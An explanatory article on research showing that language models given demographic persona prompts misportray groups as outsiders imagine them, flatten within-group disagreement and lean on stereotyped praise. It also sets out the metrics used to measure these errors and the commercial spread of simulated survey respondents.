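# How language models misportray and flatten minority groups when simulating their views

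## Asking a language model for a minority group's view

A persona prompt is an instruction to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer as a described person. Researchers, companies and political campaigns use these prompts to get opinions they have not collected from people. Often the prompt describes the person only by group labels such as race, religion, gender, age or disability, which is called demographic prompting.

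In the summer of 2023, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, instructed four models to "Speak from the perspective of [identity] living in America", using sixteen identities. One was a person with impaired vision, a category covering blind, low-vision and colourblind people. The question was about immigration, specifically legal status for illegal immigrants, border security and family-based migration. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, gave an answer about perceiving the issue differently, "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", and relying on sounds, words and feelings instead. Another answer for the same persona opened with an apology for being unable to "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border or read statistics".

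The model's answers dwell on eyesight, though the question was about policy. Blind people read statistics with screen readers and in braille, and most sighted Americans also know the border only from the news. A reader may find the focus on eyesight odd but still not know how blind Americans would have answered. Wang and colleagues therefore put the same questions to members of each group and to outsiders imitating them. They found that the model's answers as a blind person were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to blind people's own answers.

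### How the prompt changes the answer

To continue a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the words so far, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one after "Can you come", and the reverse after "Can you eat". The software picks a probable token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Because the pick is partly random, the same prompt yields different answers on different runs, so a researcher who wants 100 simulated women can run one prompt 100 times.

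A persona prompt only adds text to the start of the model's input and does not make the model look up blind people's opinions. The words "impaired vision" make the model more likely to produce whatever tended to follow such words in its training text, which probably includes talk about seeing and not seeing.

A prompt can describe the group in several ways. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tried giving the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, giving it as a free-text reply to a biographical question, and directly telling the model to pretend to be a member. Argyle and colleagues wrote short first-person backstories. The narrator of one is a young, upper-class white man who is conservative and a strong Republican, and the text stops just before he lists four words for supporters of the Democratic Party. The model continued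 with "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist".

A newer, more detailed form is the digital twin, a persona built from one real survey respondent's record. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a synthetic poll in which every human panelist has a digital twin. Each twin answers independently, so two twins with nearly the same profile can still disagree.

With multiple-choice questions, researchers can calculate a model's opinion distribution without sampling answers. Santurkar and colleagues take the probability that the model gives to each answer letter and rescale these probabilities so that they add up to one. If "A" has probability 0.42 and "B" has 0.18, the model's opinion distribution is 70% A and 30% B.

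### Four reasons for naming an identity

Wang and colleagues reviewed 15 papers that use language models in place of human participants and grouped the reasons for including an identity in the prompt.

- The answer may depend on membership. "What is it like to be a woman in American society today?" is a question only for women.
- Identity may be relevant without settling the matter, as in political polls or surveys on workplace harassment. The immigration question belongs here.
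- The judgment may be subjective. Annotators who label messages as toxic or harmless do not all agree, and their backgrounds have something to do with it. One of the test messages was "I don't get government benefits just for being white", which contains no vulgar word and is hostile to Black people all the same.
- The researcher may only want more varied answers, for instance when testing a product. The example here asks about the role of technology in therapy, such as chatbots.

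The stakes differ between these uses. When the question is what it is like to be a woman, women's own accounts are the evidence, so using a model's answer instead excludes the only people who could provide it. Someone who wants forty different reactions to a therapy chatbot may not care whether any of them is typical of anyone. But Wang and colleagues point out that naming identities can only widen the range of answers if identity affects those answers in one of the other ways.

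### Four targets, and the ways to miss them

A simulation method can estimate some targets well and others badly, so its accuracy depends on what it is supposed to estimate. The target might be one person's answer, a group's average answer, the spread of answers within a group, or the difference between two groups. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) similarly distinguishes between predicting individuals, estimating how opinions are distributed and comparing groups, and tests each separately.

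An invented example helps to distinguish them. Suppose that 50% of a majority group and 70% of a minority group support some policy. The real difference between the groups is 20 percentage points, and 30 in every 100 members of the minority disagree with their group's prevailing view. A researcher then simulates 100 people from each group.

Suppose the researcher also asks outsiders to answer as if they belonged to the minority, and 88% of them back the policy. If 85% of the simulated members back it, the simulation is 3 points from the outsiders' imitation and 15 points from the members' own answers. This is called misportrayal, when a simulated answer is closer to how outsiders imitate a group than to what its members say. The researcher could find the error in the average by surveying members, but would need the survey of outsiders to see that the simulation is closer to their imitation.

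Flattening means that a group's simulated members vary less in their views than its real members do. In the extreme case, if 30 out of 100 real members oppose a policy, all 100 simulated members support it.

The remaining errors concern the difference between the groups. Wang, Shan and Ku divide the simulated difference by the real one. A ratio of 1 means the two are equal. A ratio between 0 and 1 means the simulated difference is too small (compression), a ratio above 1 means it is too large (exaggeration), and a ratio below 0 means it is in the wrong direction (reversal).

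| Who answers | Majority in favour | Minority in favour | Difference in points | Ratio to the real difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50% | 70% | 20 | 1 |
| Simulation with compression | 50% | 54% | 4 | 0.2 |
| Simulation with exaggeration | 50% | 90% | 40 | 2 |
| Simulation with reversal | 50% | 40% | −10 | −0.5 |
| Simulation in which all minority members agree | 50% | 100% | 50 | 2.5 |

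The last row shows both flattening and exaggeration, because removing the minority's dissenters also moves its average further from the majority's. The row with 90% support is a milder case, in which the gap has doubled and 10 of the 30 dissenters remain. A model can thus make people sound too alike and groups sound too different at the same time. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports both errors for Pew's synthetic respondents, whose answers exaggerated subgroup differences and were nearly unanimous on some questions.

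Compression can occur without flattening. At 54% support, the simulated minority contains 46 dissenters, more than the real one. Some papers also call shrunken differences between groups "flattening", which makes their results hard to compare. Here the word means only a loss of variety within a group.

A simulation can also get the difference between two groups right while getting both averages wrong. If it puts the majority at 30% and the minority at 50%, and both figures are off by 20 points in the same direction, the 20-point gap is still correct.

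Scoring a simulation by how many individuals it gets right can favor one that leaves out dissent. Suppose each of the 100 simulated members stands in for a particular real person, and 70 of those people would say yes and 30 would say no. If every simulated member says yes, 70 answers match. If 70 say yes and 30 say no, as in the real group, but the answers are assigned at random, only 58 match on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). A high score for individual matches is therefore no evidence that a model has captured disagreement within a group.

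With 100 people on each side, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 4 or 10 points. So Wang, Shan and Ku count a difference only when it is at least 5 points and its 95% interval excludes zero. Under that rule, a 4-point gap counts as missed no matter how many people are simulated, and the 10-point reversal would need a larger sample to count as a reversal.

### Early hopes and the first doubts

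The idea that a model could stand in for many kinds of people dates from 2022, when Aher, Arriaga and Kalai reran classic experiments on language models in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. They created different participants by changing only the surname and title (Mr, Ms or Mx). In most experiments, larger models came closer to the human results, which suggested that the remaining errors might go away as models grew.

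Argyle and colleagues made the most influential case for simulating groups' views with a language model, using GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. They argued that GPT-3 contained many biases, each tied to a different kind of person, rather than the one uniform slant critics had assumed in such models, and that the right backstory could select among them. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely a model mirrors the attitudes of real subgroups.

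The silicon sampling method was meant to address the objection that people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the country. The researcher takes backstories B from a representative survey and has the model supply only the votes V that go with them, so the estimate combines P(B) from the survey with P(V | B) from the model. If the model gets P(V | B) right, the skew in who writes online no longer matters. But P(V | B) is the model's portrayal of people with a given background, so the estimate for a minority group depends on how accurately the model portrays that group.

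In the main test, GPT-3 received up to ten facts about each participant in the American National Election Studies of 2012, 2016 and 2020, including race, gender, age, ideology and party. It then completed a sentence about whom the person had voted for. The simulated votes correlated with the reported votes at 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 in the three years, where 1 would be perfect. In a separate test, human judges believed that a person had written 61.7% of the word lists by people and 61.2% of those by GPT-3.

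The subgroup results look less reassuring now than they did then. The correlation between simulated and real votes was 0.99 or higher for strong partisans. For independents it was 0.31, 0.41 and, in 2020, 0.02, when the simulated vote matched the real one 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues fairly replied that independents are the hardest voters for anyone to predict. For Black respondents in 2012, the simulated votes matched the real ones 97% of the time, yet the correlation was only 0.71. Black voters overwhelmingly chose the Democrat that year, so a model that assigned all of them a Democratic vote would also have scored very high on agreement, while giving a researcher no information about those who voted otherwise. Argyle and colleagues claimed accuracy only for overall patterns, not for individuals.

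A few months later, Santurkar and colleagues ran a much wider test, with less encouraging results. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 Pew survey questions and the answers of 60 American demographic groups. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with these groups, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes answers more the further they are from the human ones on the scale of options. With no persona in the prompt, each of the 60 groups resembled the American public more closely than any of the models did. All the models represented some groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and Mormons.

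They then tried steering, or changing whose views a model expresses, by prompting the models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. For each question they kept the result from whichever of three prompt styles worked best, which favors the models. Most models moved somewhat closer to the views of the named group, but the gains tended to be about the same for every group, so a model that had represented some groups worse than others continued to do so.

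The loss of dissent was very clear in OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had been further trained on human feedback. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, even without a persona. On contentious topics, its answers converged on the most common view among liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Judged only by its most common answers, the model would have seemed highly representative of Democrats.

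The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues supplied party and ideology and asked about a presidential vote, which those two facts nearly determine for most Americans. Santurkar and colleagues supplied a single label, such as "Jewish" or "Asian", and asked hundreds of questions on which members of the group disagree. The second task is much closer to asking a model for a minority group's view. All of the models tested are long out of date, and only tests on newer ones can show which of the failures remain.

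### Who uses simulated respondents now

The method has spread despite these doubts. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026), a sceptic, counts several prominent startups and hundreds of research papers devoted to it. Wang, Shan and Ku describe how academic researchers also use models to fill in answers to questions that real panelists skipped and to predict answers to new ones.

Market research is the largest commercial use of simulated respondents. Mother Jones reported in 2026 that Qualtrics, an established survey company, and newer firms such as Synthetic Users sell access to them. In July, Simile, a startup that builds AI twins of real consumers, raised $200 million at a $2 billion valuation, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026).

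The use of simulated respondents has also spread to politics. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes simulated focus groups that campaigns can fill with voters of chosen ethnicities, sexualities and religions. In Brazil, campaigns have begun to replace interviews and group discussions with synthetic voters, according to Superinteressante's *O eleitor sintético*. Vendors there advertise accuracy of 80% to 89%, which no audit has confirmed. Readers may not always know when a figure comes from a simulation. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) reports that the news site Axios cited a figure on trust in doctors and nurses without at first disclosing that it came from a simulation by the startup Aaru.

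Simulation is especially tempting for minority groups. A poll of 1,000 people contains about 20 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population, too few to report on, and finding more costs money. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?* summarises a 2024 review led by William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University, which found that proposals to replace participants often promised to increase diversity by simulating vulnerable people who might not otherwise come forward.

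CVS Health, the American pharmacy and insurance company, already works this way. Simile helped it build more than 100,000 digital twins from the responses of over 400,000 consenting people. IT Brew's *How CVS Health is exploring digital twin technology* (2026) mentions that the twins are used to study hard-to-reach populations such as the immunocompromised. A company executive says the simulations are 85% to 95% accurate compared with traditional studies, but this overall figure does not show how accurate the twins are for the immunocompromised, whom traditional studies have trouble reaching.

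## Outsiders' portrayals in place of self-description

A model that simulates immunocompromised patients should reproduce what those patients say. Its training text probably contains plenty of their writing, but people rarely mention their immune systems when they post a recipe or complain about a landlord, so nothing connects that writing with the word "immunocompromised". The word probably appears in medical advice, news reports and arguments about public health, and many of the people who write those are healthy.

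Wang and colleagues make this argument about group labels in general. They use it to explain why GPT-4's answers as a blind person resembled other people's imitations of blind people, and they expect the same failure in any model trained the same way.

### Why a label leads to talk about the group

A researcher who simulates a group wants to know how likely an answer is given that its author belongs to the group, but a language model learns how likely an answer is given the words before it. These probabilities differ because authors rarely state their identity online, while outsiders often use the group's label.

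Suppose a model's training text contains 10,000 posts about immigration, of which blind people wrote 200. In 190 of those 200, the author never mentions being blind. Another 30 posts mention blindness but were written by sighted people, such as a charity worker or the brother of a blind immigrant. When a prompt contains the word "blind", the model favours text like the 40 posts that mention blindness, and sighted people wrote 30 of those. The 190 posts are by far the best evidence of what blind people think about immigration, but they influence the answer no more than any other posts that don't mention blindness, because nothing in them marks their authors as blind.

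Even the ten posts in which blind authors mention their blindness are not typical of what blind people write. People tend to mention a disability when it is relevant to their point, so a model that drew only on these ten posts might still overemphasize eyesight. An answer that focuses heavily on the identity therefore doesn't prove that the model is reproducing an outsider's view.

Wang and colleagues argue that text about a group is at least as likely to come from outsiders as from members, but they did not count the authors in any training set, and nobody knows the real proportions. They limit the claim to models trained to predict online text, and leave open whether a model trained on text that records each author's identity would have the same problem. Their account has some indirect support. Prompts with a name such as Darnell Pierre, which authors do attach to their writing, often brought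 Black personas closer to Black participants' answers than the identity label did.

The account also suggests which groups should be most affected. Linguists call a social category "marked" when people name it explicitly and "unmarked" when they take it for granted. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) cites research showing that American texts often mention the race of people who are not White and usually leave it out for people who are. If White people rarely remark on being White, much of the text that mentions whiteness may come from people of other races. Wang and colleagues suspect that outsiders also write much of the text about non-binary people and people with impaired vision, in this case because both groups are a frequent subject of public discussion.

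### What filters remove before training

Developers usually clean web text before training a model on it, which could worsen the imbalance if the cleaning removed more of group members' writing than of outsiders'. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters on 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two are word lists, one of slurs (Hatebase) and one of sexual vocabulary (Shutterstock). The other two are classifiers that score text for toxicity or abuse.

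The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. The slur list flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than those about cisgender people, and the classifiers flagged the two groups at similar rates. Among the filters, only the Shutterstock list over-flagged sentences about transgender people, although the abstract describes the over-flagging as occurring "across systems".

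These percentages are rough. Stranisci and colleagues describe the sample as sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so 76.8% is not the share of all transgender mentions that the list would remove. The numbers also don't quite fit that description. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions would add up to at least 100%, but they add up to only 77%.

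The audit also covered three guardrails, models that screen text for harmful content while a chatbot is in use. All three flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The paper's results for non-binary people are inconsistent. The text says all three guardrails flagged them more often than men, but the table shows two flagging them less often. Because guardrails work on a finished model, they can block its answers but do not explain what it learned from its training text.

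The main limitation for the authorship explanation is that Stranisci and colleagues counted how often groups were mentioned, not who wrote the text. A deleted sentence about a transgender woman may have been written by her or by an outsider. If a filter deletes both kinds at the same rate, the model gets less text about the group, but the share written by outsiders stays the same. That share rises only if the filter deletes members' own writing at a higher rate.

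Filtering harmful text out of training data may make personas sound more like outsiders. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier research in which harm detectors misread slurs that queer speakers had reclaimed, and did worst on text by the communities they were meant to protect. Two linguistics students who reviewed 500 of the audited sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. In the students' reasons, the researchers found 16 cases where removal would lose first-person testimony. But the audit did not compare models trained with and without the filters, so it cannot show that filtering has this effect on personas.

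### How people imitate another race

Sounding like an outsider matters mainly if outsiders describe a group differently from how its members describe themselves. *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal* (Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea, 2022) tested this by asking Black and White crowdworkers to answer a set of prompts twice, once as themselves and once as a person of the other race and the same gender. Because the same people wrote both versions, differences in education or writing skill cannot explain why the versions differ.

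The researchers then trained classifiers to tell real self-descriptions from imagined ones. Some of the features that best identified the imagined ones were known racial stereotypes. The errors people make when imitating another race are therefore systematic rather than random, and some follow these stereotypes.

Kambhatla and colleagues also found more stereotypes and generalizations in White participants' responses than in Black participants'. Cheng and colleagues, who later gave the same prompts to language models, report that White people's descriptions of themselves as Black contained the most stereotypes of the four combinations of writer's race and portrayed race. An outsider's portrayal can therefore be a worse substitute for one group's self-description than for another's.

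That comparison covered self-descriptions rather than opinions on topics such as healthcare, and it included only two races, a small part of the identities that people put into persona prompts. Wang and colleagues extended it to more groups and to political questions, and included language models.

### Members, outsiders and four models

Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. For each of sixteen identities, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as if they were members. The identities were:

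- Black, White and Asian people
- women, men and non-binary people
- Black women, Black men, White women and White men
- Baby Boomers, Millennials and members of Generation Z
- people with attention deficit disorder (ADD or ADHD), people with impaired vision, and people without disabilities

Four models then answered each question 100 times under each persona: the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and two much smaller open models, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. The makers of Wizard Vicuna Uncensored had removed moralizing answers from its training data, which let the researchers check that safety training had not caused their results. All the runs took place in July and August 2023.

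One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two more were about political topics. To give identity the best chance of affecting the answers, the researchers started with seven topics from a large 2022 election survey and, for each kind of identity, chose the two where answers depended on it most. Racial groups, for example, were asked about healthcare and criminal justice, and disability groups about immigration and climate change. The racial groups also judged whether three messages were toxic, and the gender groups rewrote complaints in a positive light.

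Everyone answered in their own words. Before comparing the answers, the researchers deleted explicit identity words such as "woman", so that an opening like "As a woman" would not decide the result. They then measured similarity in six ways, two for each of three aspects of an answer:

- Wording. The Jaccard distance between two texts is 1 minus the share of their words and word pairs that occur in both. The researchers took the average distance from the model's answers to all of a group's answers, and the distance to the closest one.
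- Meaning. A program called Sentence-BERT turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Again the researchers took the average distance and the distance to the closest answer.
- Position on a five-point scale, for instance from conservative to liberal. Participants rated their own answers and GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers. The researchers compared the average ratings, and also how far the ratings would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other.

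The closest-answer measure is the one that Wang and colleagues feature most. For each of the model's answers, they found the most similar answer among the 100 from members and noted the distance. They did the same with the 100 from outsiders, and averaged both distances over all the model's answers. Here is an invented case with three answers:

| Model's answer | Distance to the closest member's answer | Distance to the closest outsider's answer |
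|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Answer C is slightly closer to a member's answer, but on average the model's answers are closer to the outsiders' by 0.03. A t-test estimates how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference that large.

Average distance can mislead where distance to the closest answer does not, because it also depends on how varied a group's answers are. Suppose members' ratings spread evenly over a five-point scale, outsiders' ratings spread evenly over 2, 3 and 4, and the model always answers 3. The model is then an average of 1.2 points from members and about 0.67 from outsiders, even though both groups average 3 and both include people who chose 3. A result that holds on several measures is therefore more convincing than a large result on one.

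Wang and colleagues counted how often a model's answers were closer to outsiders' answers than to members' by a statistically significant margin. Each persona has 24 comparisons for the question about living with the identity (six measures for each of four models) and 48 for the two political questions together. The table shows the personas they singled out, with a dash where they gave no count.

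| Persona | Living with the identity (of 24) | Political questions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Member of Generation Z | – | 27 |
| Woman | – | 26 |

If the models were equally close to members and outsiders, chance would produce about one such result in each column. Only the personas of non-binary people and people with impaired vision were closer to outsiders than to members in most comparisons on both kinds of question.

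Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal in the annotation tasks, judging toxicity and rewriting complaints. Members and outsiders differed least on these tasks, and the persona barely changed the models' answers. When two groups answer almost alike, a model can hardly be closer to one than to the other, so this result doesn't show that the models captured what members of a minority find offensive.

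### Majority groups can be misportrayed too

White people, the largest racial group in the United States, have the highest count in the table, so being in a minority is not what makes a persona sound like an outsider. This result fits the authorship explanation, which depends on who uses a label rather than how many people it covers. It is less clear why the count for the White persona drops from 23 of 24 to 15 of 48 on political questions, when the label in the prompt is the same, and Wang and colleagues do not explain the drop.

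Black people and Black women were among the groups whose own answers differed most clearly from outsiders' imitations, so a model that copied outsiders should have been easy to detect. Yet neither persona is among those that Wang and colleagues singled out. This would make sense if Black Americans themselves write much of the text that mentions being Black. But the researchers proposed their explanation after seeing which personas did badly, and nobody has independently measured how often members and outsiders use each label.

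Equally large errors can harm some groups more than others. A company that gets White Americans wrong can usually check the result against plenty of survey data, but a simulation of non-binary people may be the only data it has on them. Wang and colleagues also stress the long history of outsiders speaking for disabled people.

### How much weight the counts can bear

The 24 comparisons for a persona are not independent, because the six measures rate the same answers and all four models are compared with the same 100 members and 100 outsiders. If those 100 members happened to be unusual, every comparison would be affected.

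Collecting more answers from the model cannot fix this. The sample in the closest-answer tests is the model's 100 answers, so running GPT-4 a thousand times would make smaller differences statistically significant but would not add any blind people to the study.

The two groups also differed in age. Of the 100 non-binary participants, 81 were under 35, compared with 49 of the 100 outsiders who imitated them. Age may therefore explain part of the difference between their answers.

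Some participants probably used a chatbot to write their answers. One of the researchers read eight sets of answers to the question about living with the identity and estimated how many participants had done so. The researcher's estimate was 6 of the 100 people imitating a non-binary person and 2 of the 100 non-binary people. For the answers about being a woman, it was 8 of the imitators and none of the women. The researchers found no reliable way to filter these answers out, so they left them in.

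Such answers could make a model look more like the outsiders than it is. A few of them would barely change an average, but a single chatbot-written answer could be the closest match for many of the model's own. Closest-answer comparisons make up a third of the total (8 of 24 and 16 of 48). Even if all of them were wrong, at least 8 of the 16 results for non-binary people on living with the identity would remain, and 16 of the 32 on politics. The finding for women is more fragile, because only 10 of the 26 results would remain.

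The counts don't measure how large the misportrayal is. A difference of 0.03 between embeddings can be statistically significant and still make no difference to a reader. The comparison is also relative, so a model's answers can be closer to outsiders' than to members' while being far from both or close to both. For many identities, members' and outsiders' answers did not differ significantly, and Wang and colleagues concede that the model's lean towards outsiders may not be very notable in those cases.

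The harm also depends on what a researcher wants from the answers. Only the five-point ratings, a third of the comparisons, concern the position an answer takes. On political questions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were not much more liberal than the members they were simulating. So a simulated blind person may support roughly the same immigration policy as a real one but give an outsider's reasons for it. A pollster who needs only the share in favour might still get a usable estimate. But the answers would mislead someone who wants to know why blind people hold their views, which is what open-ended questions are for.

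The results may also depend on how the prompt is worded. Wang and colleagues tried four phrasings and found that the answers largely overlapped, except with GPT-3.5. But they ran this check only for Black women, with a question about where they like to go on vacation, so the results for blind or non-binary personas might still change with a different prompt.

### Models since 2023

No one appears to have published a repeat of this comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. The prediction that newer models will behave the same way rests on the authorship argument and on the effect having appeared in both GPT-4 and far smaller models. Greater capability alone had therefore probably not removed the problem by 2023, but developers have since changed their training data and methods.

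More recent work still finds a gap between simulated and real members of a group. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) compared generated personas with real people in Bangladesh on culturally specific questions. The real people's answers scored higher in every category of a scale for how people perceive a persona. The study did not include imitations by outsiders, so it cannot show whether the simulated answers resemble an outsider's view or are wrong in some other way.

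*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models and found that non-binary personas gave the least varied self-descriptions of any gender and used the most words that set their group apart from others. This fits the earlier finding that models portray non-binary people poorly. But the study compared simulated groups only with one another, and a model could produce the same pattern by overusing phrases that non-binary people do use about themselves.

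The consent form that participants signed does not allow Wang and colleagues to release the human answers, and they have published only the models' answers. Directly testing whether a current model still sounds like an outsider would therefore require recruiting new group members and imitators, which is the expense that simulated respondents are meant to avoid.

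## Caricature and stereotyped language in simulated self-descriptions

Comparing a model's personas with one another is cheaper than recruiting group members and outsiders. Researchers have counted words that a model uses for one group but rarely for others to look for caricature, a portrayal that makes the prompted identity prominent whatever the question and overstates the traits associated with it.

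These counts rely on markedness, the habit of naming some groups explicitly and taking the dominant one for granted. The idea comes from grammar, where the English plural "cats" is marked by an added -s and the singular "cat" is unmarked. A model that treats people this way would describe a White person by their job and hobby, but a Black person by being Black.

### Finding the words that set a group apart

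*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) introduced the usual method for finding such words. Simple comparisons of the words Democrats and Republicans used in US Senate speeches about abortion failed in two opposite ways. Subtracting one party's rate of using each word from the other's made "to" the top Democratic word and "the" the top Republican word, because the rates of very common words differ by large amounts through chance alone. Dividing the odds instead put rare words on top. The odds of a Republican saying "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for "baby" and its variants, and any word that only one party used had an infinite ratio.

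Their solution was to adjust the ratio for how common each word is in general, and then divide it by its margin of uncertainty:

δ = ln[(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − ln[(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

σ² ≈ 1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α)

z = δ / σ

- y₁ and y₂ are the number of times the word occurs in texts about the group of interest and in texts about the comparison group.
- n₁ and n₂ are the total numbers of words in those two sets of texts.
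- α is a small count added to both sides, larger for words that are common in general. It keeps the ratio finite and pulls it towards "no difference". α₀ is the sum of α over all words.
- δ is the log-odds ratio. The odds of a word are its occurrences divided by those of all other words, and δ is positive when the odds are higher for the group of interest.
- σ² is the variance of δ, and its square root σ is the standard error.
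- z is the final score. Researchers usually call a word distinctive when z is above 1.96, or below −1.96 for the comparison group.

Suppose a model has written 10,000 words as Hispanic people and 10,000 as White people, and α₀ is 1,000. The counts below are invented.

| Word | Hispanic personas (y₁) | White personas (y₂) | α | δ | σ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 520 | 480 | 50 | 0.077 | 0.060 | 1.3 |
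| heritage | 40 | 4 | 2 | 1.949 | 0.436 | 4.5 |
| plumber | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 3.045 | 3.237 | 0.9 |

For "heritage", δ is ln(42/10,958) − ln(6/10,994), or 1.949, and σ is the square root of 1/42 + 1/6, or 0.436. Only "heritage" has a z above 1.96. Subtracting the raw counts would have ranked "the" first, with a difference of 40 compared with 36 for "heritage". Dividing them would have ranked "plumber" first, based on two occurrences.

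A high z means that a word is distinctive, not that it is frequent. In this example, "heritage" makes up 0.4% of the text written as Hispanic people. The score also doesn't show whether real Hispanic people use the word, since the model wrote both sets of texts.

### Why "resilient" can be a stereotype

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng and colleagues applied this method to models' descriptions of people. They collected 2,700 personas from GPT-4 and the older text-davinci-003 between December 2022 and May 2023, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself". The personas combined five racial or ethnic groups with three genders. White people and men were the unmarked groups, so a word counted as distinctive of Black women only if it distinguished their personas from both those of White people and those of men.

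The words most typical of White personas included "blue", "fair" and "blonde", which describe appearance. For Black personas, they included "strength", "community" and "resilience", and for Latino personas, "vibrant", "passionate" and "roots". For Middle Eastern personas, they included "headscarf" and "religious", and for non-binary personas, "gender", "norms" and "pronouns".

Hardly any of this language is insulting. On an automatic sentiment scale from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive), GPT-4's personas averaged 0.83 and text-davinci-003's averaged 0.93, so a check for hostile language would have flagged little of it.

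A list of known stereotypes was not much better. Cheng and colleagues tried a psychologists' list of American stereotypes about Black people, which includes "lazy" and "dangerous" as well as "tall" and "athletic". The models used none of the hostile words. Text-davinci-003 used words from the list more often for White personas than for Black ones, because it also described White people as tall and athletic.

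Calling a woman resilient is a compliment, but it implies that she has faced hardship. The models used "resilient" and "resilience" mostly for Black women and other women of color, as if hardship were a normal part of their lives. Cheng and colleagues cite critics who argue that praising people for enduring bad conditions makes those conditions seem acceptable, and health research that links the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress and suicidal behavior. However, that research concerns expectations in women's lives, and Cheng and colleagues did not measure how a chatbot's compliments affect anyone.

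Some compliments contradict an old stereotype but still remind readers of it. In personas generated by text-davinci-003, the word "independent" was distinctive only of women, and "powerful" only of Black people. When a writer mentions independence only when describing women, readers may infer that it is unusual in women.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that such praise may partly be a side effect of efforts to make models less offensive. The closest criterion to stereotyping in OpenAI's published guidelines for human raters was whether a text "denigrates a protected class", which praise would not do. But this remains a guess, because OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained these particular models.

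### Measuring caricature

It is natural for people to mention their identity when describing themselves, but stranger for identity to take over an answer about something else, as eyesight did in GPT-4's answers about immigration. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed a way to measure this in *CoMPosT*. They adapted a definition from the study of drawn caricatures, which must exaggerate a person's features while keeping the person recognizable. They call a simulated answer a caricature if it can be told apart from an unspecified person's answer (individuation) and emphasizes the persona's defining traits at the expense of the topic (exaggeration).

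Meeting the first condition alone is not a fault, because groups do hold different opinions. To test for this condition, the researchers had GPT-4 write 100 comments on a topic as, for example, a non-binary person and 100 on the same topic as "a person". They trained a classifier on the embeddings of 80% of the comments and tested it on the rest. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

Exaggeration takes more steps. For a non-binary person commenting on how to read guitar music, they are:

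1. GPT-4 writes comments as a non-binary person with no topic given, and comments on reading guitar music as "a person".
2. The log-odds method picks out the words that distinguish these two sets from each other.
3. The researchers average the embeddings of each set's words and subtract the topic average from the persona average. The result is a direction in meaning that runs from guitar music to non-binary identity.
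4. They measure how closely the comments by a non-binary person on guitar music align with that direction, using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1.
5. They rescale the result so that 0 matches comments by "a person" on guitar music and 1 matches comments by a non-binary person with no topic.

Suppose the average similarity is −0.10 for simulated comments by "a person" on guitar music, 0.30 for those by a non-binary person with no topic, and 0.10 for those by a non-binary person on guitar music. The exaggeration score is (0.10 + 0.10) / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.5, so the non-binary person's comments on guitar music are halfway between talking about the guitar and talking about being non-binary.

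GPT-4's comments on guitar music illustrate a high score. One simulated non-binary person called learning to read music an empowering way to express oneself beyond "the limits of gender" and praised how accepting the guitar community was. A simulated man said the step-by-step explanations were easy to follow. On cars, one non-binary persona favored vehicles with a gender-neutral design, while a male one recommended his 2015 Honda Civic and complained about its touchscreen.

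Cheng and colleagues tested 14 personas and the neutral "person" in online forum comments and in interviews using questions from Pew surveys. The classifier distinguished every persona from "a person" better than chance, though on the forum it had the most difficulty with "man" and "woman". In the interviews, its average accuracy was above 0.95 for every persona, so only the exaggeration scores could show which personas were more caricatured.

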